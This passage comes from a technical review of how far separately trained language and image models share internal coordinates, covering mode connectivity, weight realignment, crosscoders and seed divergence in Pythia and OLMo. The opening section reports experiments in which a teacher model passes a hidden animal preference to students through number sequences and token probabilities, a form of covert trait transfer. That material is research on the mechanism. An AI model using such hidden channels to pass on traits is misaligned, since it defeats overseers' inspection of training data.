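| Data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Every row had more successes than chance would explain. Sharing initial weights helped considerably in Pythia but not in OLMo. In both families, transfer was far stronger within a single model. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long fine-tuning that also damaged the student's general language ability.

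Tang and colleagues also found that the runs in the public PolyPythias collection meant to differ only in their initial weights did not use different initialisation seeds. The researchers had to train two new models for this comparison. Earlier studies that used the faulty runs to isolate the effect of initialisation need rechecking.

Transfer between runs doesn't necessarily mean the runs share geometry. In Pythia, number sequences that kept only the teacher's overall number frequencies retained 40% to 92% of the transfer within a model. Independent runs might learn some of the same statistical links between numbers and animals from similar text, and respond similarly to those frequencies.

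The researchers also trained students directly on the teacher's probabilities for every next token. This passed a preference for bears between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But the probabilities include those for animal names, so the signal is less hidden than in a list of numbers. In a version that used only the teacher's most probable tokens, almost none of the transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M remained once the researchers removed animal names from the loss.

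### What a successful transfer proves

A working map shows that two runs correspond on the tested inputs, as far as the task requires. To support a shared base, the map must also work on concepts that were not used to fit it. A random split of sentences doesn't test this, because both halves cover mostly the same topics. *Double Trouble* (2026) uses a better design. It fits a rotation on one set of English words, then checks whether different concepts have the same positions along lines such as the one joining two opposites. For training seeds, one could fit the map on prose and test it on program code.

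Refitting the map on shuffled pairs is another check, because any success that remains can't come from shared meaning. It is especially important for steering, where roughly matching a few strong directions might be enough to change a model's behaviour.

For many runs to share a base, the maps must also pass the loop test. The test suits Zhou and colleagues' rotations, which were fitted separately, and their nine languages provide 84 groups of three to check. It doesn't suit anchor descriptions, because they map every model through the same list of similarities.

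## When in training do runs part, and do coordinates settle?

Under the local-chart hypothesis, coordinates could be specific to a whole run or to a single checkpoint. If they settle early in training, a tool built at step 50,000 will still work at step 100,000 of the same run, and one map to another run could work for most of training. If they keep changing, both the tool and the map will need refitting. McCann compared two checkpoints of a Pythia-70m run and found an intermediate result, with the rotation between them about half as far from the identity as a random rotation.

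### Splitting one run into two

Frankle and colleagues introduced the standard experiment in 2020. They trained a network for some number of steps, copied it, and trained both copies to the end on differently ordered data. They then moved in a straight line from one copy's final weights, $\theta_A$, to the other's, $\theta_B$, and measured the error along the way. With a loss $\ell$ in place of the error, the height of the barrier between the copies is

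$$B = \max_{0\le\alpha\le 1}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B\big) - \alpha\,\ell(\theta_A) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta_B)\Big].$$

Two networks have linear mode connectivity when the error barrier between them is near zero. When Frankle and colleagues split a ResNet-20 into copies at the start of training on CIFAR-10, a high error barrier separated the final networks. When they split it after about 3% of training, error stayed low along the straight path between them. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet reached this point after about 20% of training.

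A barrier can separate two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units, so it doesn't show that they have learned different things. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute $|x|$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Swapping the units leaves the function unchanged, but averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks gives each unit an incoming weight of 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

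A low barrier, by contrast, suggests that the units already line up. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) recounts one explanation, layerwise linear feature connectivity, in which each layer's activations in the averaged network are roughly proportional to the average of the two original networks' activations. This holds only if each unit does much the same job in both original networks. Frankle's result therefore suggests that an image classifier's coordinates become fixed early in training, in the sense that later randomness no longer changes which unit does what.

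Frankle's copies saw different data for the rest of training, so the experiment doesn't show how small a difference can separate them. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) gave both copies the same batches in the same order and changed one copy's weights only once, at the split. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier at the end. The same small changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only changes about 10% as large as the initial weights led to a barrier.

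A longer warm-up (the initial period in which the learning rate rises), larger batches and a wider, shallower network all made training more stable, while Adam and weight decay made it less stable. Combining the longer warm-up with the wider network didn't remove the barrier between copies split at the start. Two runs with different seeds differ in far more than one weight, so we should expect a barrier between them even if they learn the same structure.

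Coordinates that have settled for one task can become unstable again on the next. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a MultiBERT model from its checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. The longest-trained checkpoint led to the largest barriers on two of the five tasks, which test whether one text answers or follows from another. Longer pretraining also reduced stability in some cases when they fine-tuned the language model OLMo on arithmetic problems. The distance between two copies' weights predicted the barrier well in image models but hardly at all in the language models, so it isn't a reliable sign of whether coordinates have diverged.

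### Realigning the weights

If barriers between seeds come from the order of the units, reordering one network's units should remove them. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth et al., 2022) tested this by pairing units with similar incoming and outgoing weights. Afterward, loss stayed low along the straight line between the weights of independently trained image classifiers, but a ResNet-20 had to be 32 times its usual width.

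This need for width weakens the result as evidence of shared units. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found that widening the networks can produce low-loss paths without reordering, if one rescales the averaged network's outputs before converting them to probabilities. Each layer of the averaged network then outputs a weighted sum of the two networks' activations, with weights that shrink exponentially with depth. This is probably because a very wide layer can carry both networks' signals with little interference. The averaged network acts as an ensemble of two networks that may have entirely different coordinates. A low barrier at great width is therefore evidence of matching units only if the barrier is clearly higher without the reordering.

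Reordering units can fail at ordinary width. When Kwok and colleagues applied the same matching method to the copies they had split, the barriers didn't fall at all. They take this as a sign that the copies compute different functions, and note that the copies' activations also became less similar as the barriers grew. The failed reordering is weak evidence for different functions, because the method needed 32 times the width to work fully on independent runs. Two networks could also span the same subspace with different units, as Li, Yosinski and colleagues suggested in 2015. No reordering would then match the units, but a linear map would still convert one network's activations into the other's.

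Transformers need more than reordering because their residual streams can rotate. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, aligned two networks with three kinds of transformation:

- one orthogonal matrix for the whole residual stream;
- a permutation of the neurons in each MLP layer;
- a matrix for each attention layer that pairs heads, or splits one head into weighted copies.

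They compared two heads using the product of the query and key matrices and the product of the value and output matrices. Any change of coordinates inside a head cancels in these products. Their most flexible method started from an alignment of the weights, then trained the transformations to lower the averaged network's loss.

Theus and colleagues used these transformations to find straight paths with low or zero barriers between pairs of independently trained GPT-2 models and pairs of independently trained image transformers. Permutations alone often left a barrier. The low-barrier paths are the best evidence from weights for a shared base in transformers, because a single rotation has to work for every layer that reads from or writes to the residual stream. They also make McCann's claim that aligning the weights conflicts with aligning the activations less plausible as a general rule.

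The trained alignment has many adjustable numbers, though. At width 768, the rotation alone has 294,528, and training tunes them until the averaged network works. Repeating the procedure on two networks trained on unrelated data would show how low the barrier can get when there is little to align. Theus and colleagues also got better results by allowing "soft" permutations, which blend neurons, but these no longer preserve the original network's function exactly.

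*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends the approach to layers that combine several small MLPs, called experts. The method first matches the experts of two models, then the neurons inside each matched pair. The low-loss paths it finds connect fine-tuned models, many of which have experts only in the first layer, so they add little evidence about full pretraining runs.

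### One dictionary for many checkpoints

Barriers compare networks at the end of training. To follow individual features through training, researchers use crosscoders, which are SAEs that learn a single dictionary for several sets of activations. If $h_c(x)$ is the activation vector at checkpoint $c$, a crosscoder computes

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_c E_c\,h_c(x) + b\Big), \qquad \hat h_c(x) = D_c f(x) + b_c .$$

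The encoders $E_c$ combine the activations from all the checkpoints into one list $f$ of feature strengths, and the function $\sigma$ keeps most entries at zero. Each checkpoint's decoder $D_c$ rebuilds that checkpoint's activations from the same list. Feature $i$ has one pattern of activity over the text but a separate direction, column $i$ of $D_c$, at each checkpoint. The training penalty grows with the length of these columns, so a feature that doesn't help to rebuild a checkpoint's activations should have a column near zero there. Researchers read the length of the column as the strength of the feature at that checkpoint.

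Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B, using one middle layer of each model. They found two main types of feature. Initialisation features exist in the random network, weaken suddenly around step 128, recover, and then slowly fade. Emergent features mostly begin to form around step 1,000 and peak at various later points.

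Most emergent features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a feature that appears at step 1,000, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) come at that step or later.

Simple features tended to appear first. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Features that continue a repeated sequence, or that depend on wider context, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The order is only a loose tendency, because in a random sample of 100 emergent features from Pythia-160M, the correlation between a feature's complexity, as rated by an AI model, and the time it reached peak strength was only 0.31.

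Feature directions give the most direct evidence of when coordinates settle. Ge and colleagues report that most features turned sharply around step 1,000, to directions nearly perpendicular to their earlier ones. The features then turned gradually, and their final directions still clearly resembled those just after step 1,000.

The sharp turn may mark the point when the features formed rather than a real rotation. The measurements cover emergent features, whose columns are close to zero before step 1,000, and the direction of such a short vector is mostly noise. Repeating the measurement on initialisation features, which have a definite direction both before and after step 1,000, could test whether the turn is real. The gradual drift afterwards is better evidence of rotation, and it agrees with McCann's partial rotation. In Pythia, a feature's coordinates therefore seem to last longer than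 one checkpoint but less than the whole run.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied when during training features matter for subject-verb agreement. They trained crosscoders on the middle layers of three language models with about a billion parameters each, using two or three checkpoints at a time. For each feature, they estimated how much setting it to zero at each checkpoint would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb. They then divided the absolute value of each estimate by the feature's total across the checkpoints. The table gives these shares for some Pythia-1B features at three checkpoints, roughly steps 500, 2,000 and 143,000.

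| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for particular word pieces lost importance, while features for grammatical categories gained it. However, the shares measure how much a feature is used, not whether it is present. The "woman" feature may have been just as strong at 4 billion tokens as before, with other features contributing most for a time. Ge and colleagues saw something similar in Pythia-160M, where three features were, in turn, the main contributor to subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are".

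Bayazit and colleagues also compared raw activations between checkpoints. In OLMo-1B, accuracy on the task mostly levelled off by 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion. This comparison can't show whether the content of the representations changed or only their coordinates.

### What a joint dictionary assumes

The crosscoder's decoder has the same form as the shared-base equation, with checkpoints in place of runs and a long sparse list $f$ in place of the short vector $z$. It assumes that the same description of the input applies at every checkpoint. As with a joint dictionary for several runs, a good fit alone doesn't support that assumption. Evidence that a feature persists must come from the lengths of its columns, and the method influences those lengths in two ways.

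First, limited space in the dictionary makes merging more likely. Suppose one direction at step 500 responds to every word that contains "man", and a different direction at step 143,000 responds only to the singular noun. The crosscoder could give each direction its own feature, so one feature would seem to disappear and another to appear. Or it could use one feature for both, which would save a dictionary entry but add some reconstruction error. That single feature would seem to persist while its direction rotated, and the change in what it responds to would be hidden, since $f_i(x)$ has the same value for all checkpoints.

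Second, the penalty on column lengths pushes weak features toward zero. A feature that starts weak and grows slowly may therefore seem to appear suddenly. This error exaggerates births and deaths, which is the opposite of what merging does.

Ge and colleagues compared the column lengths with separately trained linear classifiers, and found that the crosscoders reconstructed activations about as well as separate SAEs did. These checks support using the lengths to measure strength, but they don't test whether a feature keeps its meaning. To test that, one could compute $f$ without a given checkpoint's encoder and measure how well the result predicts that checkpoint's activations. If prediction failed at early checkpoints but worked at late ones, the common description would hold only for late training.

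Both crosscoder studies also follow just one run of each model, so they can show how a run's coordinates drift but not whether a run with a different seed would learn the same features.

### The same stages at the same steps

Runs with different seeds develop on a similar schedule. Fehlauer and colleagues compared the output probabilities of Pythia models trained with five seeds at each of five sizes and found four phases. Until about step 16, all the models give nearly equal probability to every token. From then until step 256, the runs grow more alike as they learn how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they diverge sharply as they begin to use context. The late convergence of the larger models begins after that.

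For a while, the runs predict text in increasingly different ways, even though each run's loss falls throughout training. On rare tokens, they end up further apart than they were before training. The study includes seed 3, one of the two failed runs at 410 million parameters, so the results may understate the late agreement at that size.

The previous-token heads that Trott studied appear in the same period. For each model, he recorded the highest share of attention that any head gives to the preceding token. This share rose between about steps 512 and 2,000, and a single curve that depends only on the training step explained 95% of its variance across all seeds and all four sizes. In larger models, the rise started earlier, was steeper and reached a higher peak. The 95% partly reflects the size of the jump from an untrained to a trained model, which any curve of roughly the right shape would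 capture. Still, the curves for different seeds of the same size were close to each other.

Some of this shared timing may come from the training settings. Every Pythia seed uses the same learning-rate schedule, and the rate is still rising for much of the period when the runs diverge. Fehlauer and colleagues mention this as a possible source of artefacts.

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared four seeds of a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. They described each token in its context by 16 numbers called susceptibilities, one per head. To estimate a susceptibility, they randomly varied the head's weights around their trained values, favouring variations that kept the overall loss low. The susceptibility is the negative of the covariance between the change in overall loss and the loss on that token relative to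 the average. A negative value suggests that the head helps to predict the token, and a positive value suggests that the head hinders the prediction.

Wang and colleagues then turned these lists into a map of tokens, using a method for drawing high-dimensional data in a few dimensions. The map was long and thin, with different kinds of token, such as word endings and numbers, in different bands. It thickened while the model was learning to continue repeated sequences, and a "fin" of spaces and line breaks grew out of it. The researchers report that in all four seeds, the same kinds of token appear in the same parts of the map and the maps develop in much the same way.

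This comparison is mainly visual. One direction accounts for about 95% of the variance in the final model whose map is analysed most closely, and it largely reflects whether the heads as a whole support or oppose a token. Maps from different seeds could therefore look alike only because they order tokens similarly along this direction. Computing CKA between the seeds' susceptibilities after removing it would show how much similarity remains.

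The number of dimensions that a model uses also follows a common course. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured it by the effective rank

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of variance along the $i$-th principal direction. Two directions with equal shares give 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38. In both OLMo and Pythia, effective rank first collapsed while the learning rate was rising. It then expanded two- to threefold, as the models learned to reproduce short word sequences from their training data, and later contracted while performance on questions that need longer context improved. The same phases appeared at several model sizes and in the middle layers, but the study compared sizes and families, not seeds.

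In another experiment from the same paper, Li, Agrawal and colleagues tested Pythia-1B on four-choice science questions, and it answered 83.8% correctly. When they kept only the 50 directions with the most variance in its last layer, accuracy fell to 31.8%, not far above guessing. Removing only those 50 directions left accuracy at 83.5%. A shared base fitted to explain variance with $k = 50$ could therefore miss nearly everything the model uses for this task. Li, Agrawal and colleagues ranked directions only by variance, so a different set of 50 might still be enough.

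### Why a common schedule doesn't imply a common base

None of these developmental measures depends on coordinates. Trott's score takes the highest value over all heads, so it doesn't matter which head attends to the previous token. The token maps depend on distances between lists of susceptibilities, and reordering the heads doesn't change those distances. Effective rank doesn't change when the activations rotate, and it doesn't depend on what the directions encode, so two runs could each expand to 100 effective dimensions at step 5,000 and encode unrelated content in them.

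Seeds can learn things in the same order without sharing a common base. Token frequencies are easier to learn than rules that depend on context, and a model can't continue a repeated sequence until it can keep track of which token came before. Any network trained on the same text is likely to learn these things in the same order, however it represents them. Fehlauer's phase of divergence is an example, because all the seeds enter it at about the same step but their predictions move apart.

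Two runs could also learn the parts of a structure in different orders and still end with the same structure, so a difference in order wouldn't count against a shared base.

One could test whether representations converge along with outputs by fitting a linear map between two Pythia seeds at each checkpoint and measuring its error on new text. If the error fell steadily after step 2,000, the representations would be converging too. One could also fit the map at step 10,000 and apply it unchanged to later checkpoints. If it kept working, each run would have settled into its own coordinates, whereas if only refitted maps worked, the coordinates would still be changing between checkpoints.
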